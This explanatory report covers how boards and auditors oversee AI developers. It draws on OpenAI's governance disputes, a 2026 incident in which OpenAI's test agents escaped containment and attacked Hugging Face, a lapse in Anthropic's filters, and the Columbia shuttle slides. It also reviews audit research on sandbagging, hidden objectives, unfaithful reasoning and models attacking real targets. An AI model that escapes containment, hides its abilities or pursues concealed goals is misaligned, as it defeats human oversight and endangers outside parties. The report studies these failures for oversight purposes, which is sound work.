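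OpenAI replied by citing an investigation that the law firm WilmerHale had finished two months earlier. The firm found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot tell what the firm learned about the briefings Toner described.

More evidence emerged in the spring of 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, who accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Jurors heard from Toner and from Tasha McCauley, who was also a director when Altman was dismissed (Fortune, 2026). McCauley testified that she had worried Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board's unusual structure to work (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, TechCrunch, 2026). She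 also described a pattern of misleading statements, including one in which Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy.

Two senior executives from that period also gave evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman did not always tell the truth. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist and a board member at the time, said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal.

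This testimony supports Toner's general complaint that directors could not rely on what Altman told them. It is weaker support for her specific claim about safety processes, because the false story was about who wanted whom off the board and did not involve testing.

A release of GPT-4 in India bears more directly on that claim. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, according to Piedmont Exedra. She testified that GPT-4 had gone into use in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. That board, which was separate from the board of directors, checked models before release. Campbell did not think the model had posed a huge risk, TechCrunch reported, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, so that people could count on the process later.

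TechCrunch lists the Indian release among the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman. This account and WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal was about trust could both be right, because directors who discover a skipped safety review may stop trusting management even if they think the product is harmless. Missing a review is bad practice, but telling the board that it had happened would be much worse. Campbell's evidence establishes only that OpenAI missed the review.

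Toner's deposition suggests that even accurate briefings would have had limited value. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Directors given a truthful account of those methods would have known that the process was immature, but not whether a particular model was safe.

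The trial did not settle any of this. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Musk runs a rival developer, so the jury heard a selection of evidence that suited him. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But it was ruling on Musk's claims, so its verdict is not a finding about what Altman told the board.

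### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in a test of cyberattack skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). The dates below come from that article, Not For Private Gain, and Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

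| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | A team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. By 26 May agents had reached the open internet, which an internal team also noticed. |
| 27 June | Staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". |
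| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detected the activity, informed Hugging Face and announced what had happened. |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. According to Avcioglu, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until days after the attack ended.

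This timeline could have unfolded without anyone hiding anything. On 27 June, staff looked at the activity and decided the test could continue. They may have lacked facts, misjudged the ones they had, or felt pressure to keep going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no account of its employees' reasoning. The complaint is fair, because each of these problems would need a different fix. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the software it uses to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble did not run on these evaluations, so staff did not see some of the evidence that might have alarmed them.

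Other employees had tried to warn their superiors. The New York Times, in an article republished by DT Next, reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. The newspaper saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than recollection alone, though it did not name the employees. (It is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

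OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster". The employees complained about what happened after they raised a concern, so having channels does not address their complaint.

In the same article, employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. Altman has since said that the attack surprised him, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. If he did not know about the events of May and June, he could have briefed the directors honestly without mentioning any of them.

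### What the safety committee knew

The public record does not show what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee knew before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain models during tests. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, but this describes its role after the attack.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to explain how it had kept the committee informed. The company's agreements with the attorneys general require this report, which was due around the end of October 2026. By mid-November there was no sign of it in the press, though OpenAI may have published it without attracting attention.

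The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's case that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed others. He reported no pushback. These examples concern finished or nearly finished models, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal tests, mostly on an unreleased research model. Though the committee's remit covers development as well as release, if management mainly briefs it before launches, it could have missed the warnings because it had no scheduled briefing where it would hear about a problem in June.

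There may also have been fewer people to pass on warnings. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published in the autumn, states that shortly before the attack OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had once reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group.

In September, OpenAI introduced a process for reporting incidents. Any employee can flag one for review by the safety and alignment teams, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI then aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, with more time for complex ones. It announced the process alongside six incidents, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the discovery date for several of them, nearly four months before publication. The new deadlines are a clear improvement, but neither article mentions a step for notifying the safety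 committee, so directors could learn of an incident at the same time as the public.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that before the attack it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were out of control. The defendants include the nonprofit whose board includes the safety committee. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

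According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK notes that these were cases OpenAI reported itself, not separately confirmed cyberattacks, so some may have been minor.

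The attorney general's office says the full scope of the problem is still unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This does not show that the committee had the same trouble, since a company may be guarded with an investigator and open with its own directors. But the committee could easily check how well it is kept informed by comparing the full list of incidents with the ones it had heard about and when it heard about them.

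### Eleven months without a filter

Someone inside OpenAI knew about each warning sign, but no one at Anthropic seems to have known about a gap in its safeguards for most of a year. Anthropic uses automated filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web based its account of the gap on Anthropic's August Risk Report.

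About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, roughly 400,000 a day. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the two kinds of attacker in its policy. It also acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

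The cause was a software setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached anyone who might have reviewed them. Staff who checked the usual records for dangerous requests from contractors would have found none, just as if the filters had been working and nobody had made such a request.

After Anthropic noticed the gap, it looked for harm by having one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content, according to The Next Web. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the safety-testing transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could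 have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Next Web does not report how Anthropic first noticed the gap.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That seems reasonable, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised harmful questions that were carefully disguised. The company also concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

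In April, Anthropic found another problem on the same platforms only because of an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks by then.

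Anthropic also corrected its February Risk Report, which it had written without considering the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", not "very low" as first published. The directors and trustees who received the report were therefore given the wrong rating. They could have questioned its writers at length, and got honest answers, without finding the mistake.

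### Which channels could have caught these failures

Directors can catch a manager's inaccurate statement by asking someone else about the same fact. A director who wanted to know whether OpenAI was following its safety process could have asked the Deployment Safety Board for a dated list of the models it had reviewed, then compared it with a list of the models in use. According to Campbell's evidence, GPT-4 would have been in use in India before it appeared on the list of reviewed models. This check would have taken little work, but directors can ask for such a list only if they know the review group exists.

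Anthropic tried a broader comparison for its August report. It gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, code and staff messages, then asked whether the draft report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model replied that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating. The model is not an independent reviewer, as it acknowledged, because Anthropic built it. But directors would want to know about that disagreement, and someone with access to the same records could tell them.

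Staff need a way to reach the committee directly when executives set a warning aside. Such a channel would have suited the two OpenAI employees who sent emails. It would probably not have helped on 27 June, because people rarely go over their managers' heads about something they themselves have just decided is acceptable.

A committee can require automatic notice of certain events, whatever staff think of them. If OpenAI had been required to tell the committee within two days whenever a model under test reached the internet without permission, the committee would have heard by the end of May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The drawback is the number of notices. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control, and part-time directors with no known oversight staff would need someone to sort the serious notices from the trivial ones.

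Neither a second account nor a staff hotline would have exposed Anthropic's missing filters, because nobody had anything to report. Someone had to test for the filters, such as by sending a harmless message that they should block and checking whether they did. Spot checks might have taken a long time to find the gap. If testers had checked a random 5% of the routes into Anthropic's models each month, they would have had a 57% chance (0.95¹¹) of missing the contractor platforms for all eleven months. They also could have picked only from routes on their list, and Anthropic had left these platforms out of its February assessment.

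A better check would have been to compare the number of exchanges Anthropic's models handled with the number its filters examined. The two totals should have matched, but they would have differed by about 400,000 a day. The safety team or the board could have noticed that gap without suspecting anything about contractors.

Outside specialists could do some of this work. Apollo Research, one of the assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will see records of flagged behaviour and of how the company intervened, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo could then find a warning that staff wrote down and executives ignored. Access to such records would not have exposed the gap at Anthropic, because the setting that turned off the filters also stopped the records.

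## Judging a model from written reports alone

Most directors will never see internal records like the ones Apollo is due to receive, but they can read management's report and question the people who wrote it. That can be enough to find a serious flaw, as a slide from the US space shuttle programme shows.

### The Columbia slide

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. NASA managers had to judge whether the crew could still land safely. Boeing engineers set out their analysis in slides dated 23 January, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003). Nine days later, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

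The sixth slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Engineers call a tool conservative if it predicts more damage than actually occurs, so a manager could read the title as meaning that the wing's heat-shield tiles would fare better than calculated. The last line read "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test", which means the engineers estimated that the foam that hit Columbia had 640 times the volume of the pieces in the tests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) later put the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, still 400 times the volume of the test pieces.

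The calculations came from Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will cut into a tile. Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, and this was the "conservatism" in the title. Nobody knew whether the formula would also overestimate the damage from a piece hundreds of times larger.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted an analysis of the slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. He found six levels of headings and bullets for 11 simple sentences. The engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable error in a small test to enough damage to kill the crew. Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a more accurate title.

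A manager with no engineering training could have exposed the problem by asking how the foam in the tests compared with the foam that hit the wing. She could then have asked what Crater predicted before anyone adjusted the result. It predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which could have let hot gas burn through the wing. The engineers discounted this partly because of the small tests and partly because Crater did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

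The managers had some excuse for missing the danger. "Conservatism" was a fair description of Crater within the range where engineers had tested it, and the investigators understood how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. The top managers also heard much less than the slides contained. Engineers briefed a lower-level group for 40 minutes, and staff cut this to a three-minute item for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight.

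Asking about size would also have drawn attention to the wrong part of the wing. The foam hit the carbon panels along the wing's front edge, according to an investigators' briefing published by SpaceRef (2003). The Boeing engineers noted on their second slide that they had no data from tests of foam on these panels, but they wrote this as "No SOFI on RCC test data available", so a manager would have had to know the abbreviations or ask about them. When managers discussed the strike, they focused almost entirely on the tiles, according to Spaceflight Now.

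### Questions for an evaluation report

Directors can ask similar questions about tests of an AI model, starting with what nobody tested. For example, management may have tested one copy of a model alone, while customers will run hundreds of copies together. A list of the ways people will use the model, marking those the tests covered, would make such gaps obvious.

Boards should ask for the number of attempts behind every result. If a model behaves badly in one run out of 20, testers have a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of seeing nothing wrong in 30 runs. In 300 runs, the chance falls to about 1 in 5 million. If testers saw nothing wrong, management could accurately report "no harmful behaviour observed" after either number of runs.

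A director can also ask which result worried the testers most and why they set it aside. The Boeing engineers reported Crater's alarming prediction on the slide before the reassuring one, but their reason for discounting it was weak. She should therefore check whether management's reason applies to the case she is reviewing.

Disagreement among staff is harder to bring out. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it on such a large piece of foam. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, wanted images of the wing taken from outside the shuttle. When managers refused, he wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. Someone like Rocha may well stay silent if a director asks a full room whether anyone objects. The director would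 do better to ask the person who ran a test, by name, whether they would rely on it for this decision.

When a result is below a threshold, directors need to know how small a change would put it above. On their seventh slide, Parker and colleagues compared Columbia with an earlier flight on which foam had gouged a tile. They calculated that an impact angle two degrees higher on that flight would have tripled the gouge's depth, from 0.53 to 1.60 inches. They called the two impacts "(potentially) similar", although their table showed that Columbia's directed about ten times as much energy into the tile. Management at an AI company could do the same kind of check by recalculating a model's score with twice as many attempts or better tools.

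Finally, directors can ask what changed since the last draft. On 20 January, the engineers studying the foam strike planned to discuss their desire for images of the wing. Two days later, the agenda item read "Need/Rationale for Mandatory Viewing", because a manager had told the team's co-chair that NASA would seek images only if they were a "mandatory need". Someone who saw only the later agenda would not have known that the engineers now had to justify a request they thought was obvious. A director reading an evaluation report could ask for a copy showing the changes and an explanation of every claim that became more reassuring.

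Directors can judge a model more easily from a full report than from slides. The investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident were surprised at how often NASA officials gave them slides in place of technical reports. In *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, Tufte reviewed another NASA presentation, for a 2006 shuttle launch, and found that the main slides generally lacked units of measurement, while the back-up slides had more numbers and better thinking. A director who has time for only part of a long paper may learn more from the appendix than from the summary.

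### Laying out the argument

A structured safety argument breaks a conclusion into separate claims, then gives the evidence for each claim and the assumptions that connect the evidence to it. Without this structure, readers have to find the evidence and reconstruct the reasoning themselves. *Using CAE Diagrams to Visualise the Arguments in Accident Reports* describes this problem in accident reports, where evidence is scattered over many pages and writers leave reasoning implicit. It recommends diagrams that link each conclusion to the analysis and evidence behind it.

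Boeing's case for a safe landing could have fitted into a small table:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The tiles will suffer less damage than Crater predicts. | Crater overestimated damage in tests with small pieces, and it ignores the tiles' denser bottom layer. | This is still true for a piece 640 times larger. |
| Only the coating of the front-edge panels will suffer damage. | Engineers had tested the panels with small pieces of ice. | Foam is softer than ice, so even a large piece will do less harm. |
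| The wing will survive re-entry with several tiles missing. | A 1996 study had examined damage from debris in orbit. | An unfinished heat analysis will stay within that study's limits. |

A manager could have challenged everything in the right-hand column without doing any calculations. The engineers disclosed on their last slide that a safe return depended on the unfinished analysis, but a table would have made that dependence much harder to overlook.

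The same layout can encourage one-sided advocacy, because it asks authors for evidence that supports each claim. A team can fill in every box without mentioning a result that points the other way. Something like this happened at NASA, which kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. If engineers could not redesign a listed part, staff had to justify in writing continuing to fly with it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts that in 1988, a committee reviewing NASA's risk management found that these justifications seemed "biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'" and sometimes ignored significant evidence to the contrary. By 2003, NASA had waivers for 3,233 of the most critical items, and more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

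An extra column for the strongest evidence against each claim would help, and so would a deadline for reviewing the argument again. Management would still fill in the column, so directors should also argue the other side themselves. The Columbia investigators recommended that leaders play devil's advocate when everyone agrees, and imagined a manager demanding, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." NASA had instead asked its engineers to show there was a danger before it would get the images they needed to show it. No AI developer can strictly prove that a model is safe, but a board can still insist that management justify a release rather than leave doubters to argue against it.

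### What questions have achieved at OpenAI

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, said in November 2025 that the committee could request that a release be delayed until the company had taken certain precautions. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

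Six months later, he disclosed the two formal requests for delay when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, the committee's questions and requests for data had also caused delays "in many other times".

If "many" means more than two, ordinary questions have delayed more releases than formal requests have. This makes sense, because a committee can postpone its review while it waits for data, without anyone having to oppose management. The delays also suggest that the committee sometimes found the papers it received incomplete. But neither the reasons for the delays nor the names of the models are public. The extra data may have led OpenAI to add safeguards, or it may only have confirmed the original plan.

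### Technical members and staff

Kolter has studied AI since the early 2000s. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then worked on evaluations of frontier models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People with this background know what a good evaluation report contains, so they are more likely to notice when something is missing. They can also ask for a test that other directors have never heard of.

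Both men can also attend meetings of the corporation's board, Kolter with full observation rights and Christiano as a non-voting observer, so they can compare what management tells that board with what it tells the committee.

According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment, he will recuse himself, as a senior technical advisor, from anything to do with OpenAI and from every model evaluation. Senior technical advisor is his government job, so the most natural reading is that the recusal applies there and not to his work on the committee, where it would leave him almost nothing to do. One drawback is that he will presumably learn less about how the government's testers judge other companies' models.

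Other directors should still question what the experts tell them. Calvin Schomburg, a NASA tile expert, wrote on 22 January that a large enough piece of foam could lead to a hole burning through the shuttle's skin. In the same email, he predicted that Columbia would need only a couple of new tiles, because that was roughly what had happened the two or three times a piece that size had hit a shuttle. He also told colleagues that images of the wing were unnecessary. A manager who knew nothing about tiles could have asked how many earlier cases Schomburg was relying on.

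Even expert directors have limited time, and the committee's part-time members may have no dedicated staff to help them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of such staff. It reports that the nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March, and that the announced hires work on grants and general operations. The foundation's later announcement about Christiano does not mention staff for the committee either.

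Not For Private Gain is a campaign group, and a lack of public evidence does not prove that the committee has no help. The restructuring agreements require the corporation to give the nonprofit free staff and resources, but the contract covering this is secret. If the committee does borrow staff from the corporation, it should make sure those staff do not report to the managers whose work they are checking. Even one or two people could compare drafts and follow up on unanswered questions between meetings.

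### What a careful reader cannot find

On 21 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, could tell just by reading that NASA's argument for continuing to fly after an earlier shuttle lost foam was bad. "Rationale was lousy then and still is," she wrote. The argument amounted to saying that nothing had changed and that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights.

The next day, Ham tried to find out who wanted images of Columbia's wing. She asked several managers, who all said they had not requested any and knew of no official request. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, she did not ask the engineers analysing the foam strike, who were the ones who wanted the images. Every answer she received may have been true, but she still concluded that nobody needed the images and ended the effort to get them. Emails from worried engineers at two NASA centres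 never reached her team.

Closer reading would not have revealed those emails, or other evidence that NASA's records left out. Its problem database, for example, included only the foam strikes that staff had classified as "in-flight anomalies". Even a careful count of those entries would have been too low, and nothing in them would have shown that any strikes were missing. NASA had faced a similar problem in 1986, when managers approved the shuttle Challenger's final launch using "incomplete and sometimes misleading information", according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

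A director reading a report about an AI model can notice that a test was too small or that an assumption is weak. But if the report leaves out a failed test, and nobody she questions knows about it, its argument may look sound to her.

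## Querying the model and looking inside it

An overseer who suspects that a report leaves something out can ask her own expert to test the model. Black-box access lets the expert query the model, and white-box access also lets the expert inspect and change the numbers inside it. Both produce evidence that management did not write up, though management usually still decides which version of the model the expert gets.

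### Which version to query

The public product is the easiest version to test. It shows what customers get, with the company's filters and instructions in place. If an expert asks it for something dangerous and gets nothing useful, she cannot tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the answer or the model lacked the knowledge. Someone who got past the refusal or the filter would benefit only if the model had the knowledge. Testing the public product also comes too late to inform the decision about releasing it.

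Companies can also provide a version of a model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, and can switch off the filters around it. As Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, this gives testers a better idea of the most the model could do. Testing this version can't show how well those safeguards work, so an expert needs to test the protected version as well.

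Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can let testers read the raw text. This can help testers tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it. It can also help explain bad behaviour, as it did after Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses on its general-release models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning. But AISI also found that the model continued after being told repeatedly that the targets were real people unconnected to the test. Someone who saw only the model's actions might have attributed them to confusion.

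A model's written reasoning can also mislead. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found cases where it did not reflect what had driven the model's answer.

Anthropic also replayed the test from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The replays are useful for comparing models, but a director could easily misread the 83% as the chance of an attack in any test. In AISI's original challenge, models acted against real targets in fewer than 10% of runs.

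### What a thousand clean answers prove

Suppose an expert sends a model 1,000 independent queries, chosen at random from the ways people will use it, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, she would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing none, and a higher rate would make that result less likely. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses.

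If none of the queries produces a failure, the upper limit on the model's failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of queries. To show that a model fails no more than three times in a million uses, an expert would need about a million queries without a failure. A director who tries 20 questions and sees no failures can rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

Slightly deeper access sometimes makes rare failures easier to detect. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and some companies have let testers see these probabilities. If the model has a 0.1% chance of choosing a harmful option in a multiple-choice question, a tester can read that from a single query. Without the probabilities, she would need about 1,000 queries, on average, to see it once. The probabilities help much less with long tasks, where a failure may depend on hundreds of steps.

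The calculation also assumes random queries, but testers usually choose theirs by hand. If 1% of a model's uses are long jobs with software tools, and it fails one in ten of these and nothing else, it will fail 1,000 times in a million uses. An expert who sends only short questions will never see a failure, however many she sends. A thousand rewordings of the same 20 questions also don't count as a thousand independent queries.

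Some behaviour depends on who is asking. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to behave normally with everyone else. A director would be unlikely to discover this by asking such a model for feedback on her own work.

The model may also change during the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes providers substituting weaker models without notice when their systems are overloaded, and updating models partway through an evaluation. If a company replaced a model after 500 of the expert's 1,000 queries, she would have only 500 results for the new version, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.6%. If the model recognises that it is being tested, even a million answers without a failure may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

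### Two views of black-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside testers need more than black-box access, which was all that most testers of proprietary models had at the time. With black-box access, testers cannot try every input, so they must guess which ones matter and can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues compare this kind of testing to judging software without reading or changing its code.

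"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that access to a model's internals and to records of its training and deployment allows much more scrutiny than queries alone. The paper supports this largely by describing the extra techniques that deeper access makes possible. That is strong evidence that auditors could do more with such access, but weaker evidence that they would reach better conclusions.

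In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, and think it also has advantages. If a model gives a harmful answer, nobody can dispute that the system produced it, whereas a worrying pattern in its internals may never affect what it does. Auditors can use the same queries on different models and repeat them after the company changes its training methods. Queries also cost less than deeper inspection, and the company does not have to reveal its code or data.

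The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that auditors will often need more than queries. But they doubt that auditors often need access to everything, partly because an audit required of many companies cannot be tailored to each system.

Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much evidence is enough by treating an audit as a statistical test with a starting presumption, much as a court presumes innocence. The choice of presumption makes a large difference. If a board presumes a model fails more than once in 1,000 uses, management needs about 3,000 clean queries to overturn that presumption at 95% confidence. If the board presumes the model is safe, 100 clean queries will seem to support that view, even though a model that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass such a test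 about 90% of the time.

### Training the model and reading its internals

A language model contains a huge set of numbers, called parameters, that its developer adjusts during training. As the model processes a prompt, it uses the parameters to calculate other numbers, called activations, which determine the next word. An expert with white-box access can study both.

The expert can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on examples she chooses. This can reveal an ability that the model has but does not show. The company can run the training on its own computers, so she does not need a copy of the parameters.

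AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well such methods expose sandbagging. One team prepared five models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Two performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse investigators.

A second team spent up to 160 person-hours querying the five models and reading their activations, without knowing which were sandbagging. It judged only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and classifying all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

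Training on a single correct example from the relevant test was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The investigators still struggled to identify them because harmless models sometimes improved too. A board deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know what it can do, and may not need to know whether it was hiding anything. The board can ask for scores from after this kind of training. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use the method routinely for now, but warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides its ability for reasons of its own.

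The team read activations using probes, small programs trained on labelled examples to recognise patterns linked to behaviour such as deception. The probes correctly identified one of the sandbagging models, but the double negatives and other odd habits also triggered them. The investigators found the results hard to interpret and therefore hard to trust.

Training data can show whether a model was trained on dangerous material or on the questions in a test it passed. Access to this data is technically documentary access, but experts often combine it with white-box methods.

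### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known comparison of kinds of access is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated system that scores answers during training, then trained it to conceal this objective. They asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model.

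Three of the teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried unusual prompts and read the model's activations using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this contrast as evidence about the value of access.

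This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team limited to queries. The other three teams had both the parameters and the training data, so the result does not show which they needed. Marks and colleagues had taught the model about the scoring errors partly through specially written documents, which were unusually clear evidence for anyone searching the training data. If an unwanted objective arose by accident, the data might contain no such documents.

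### Better access, mixed results

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an experiment once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator for AuditBench. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour, and it repeated the exercise 16 times with each set of tools.

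With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one that used a second AI model to write many varied inputs, raised this to 58%. White-box tools helped with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But they made the investigator slightly worse with the models that had the strongest training against confessing.

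In one case, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator found it in one of 16 attempts through conversation, eight with sparse autoencoders, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. One white-box method, meant to make models more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because it produced false confessions of faults.

These results weaken the assumption that deeper access always gives better answers. But a chat window may still not be enough, because the best black-box tools relied on ways of prompting that ordinary products may not offer. The investigator was also a relatively small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a skilled person might have made better use of the white-box evidence.

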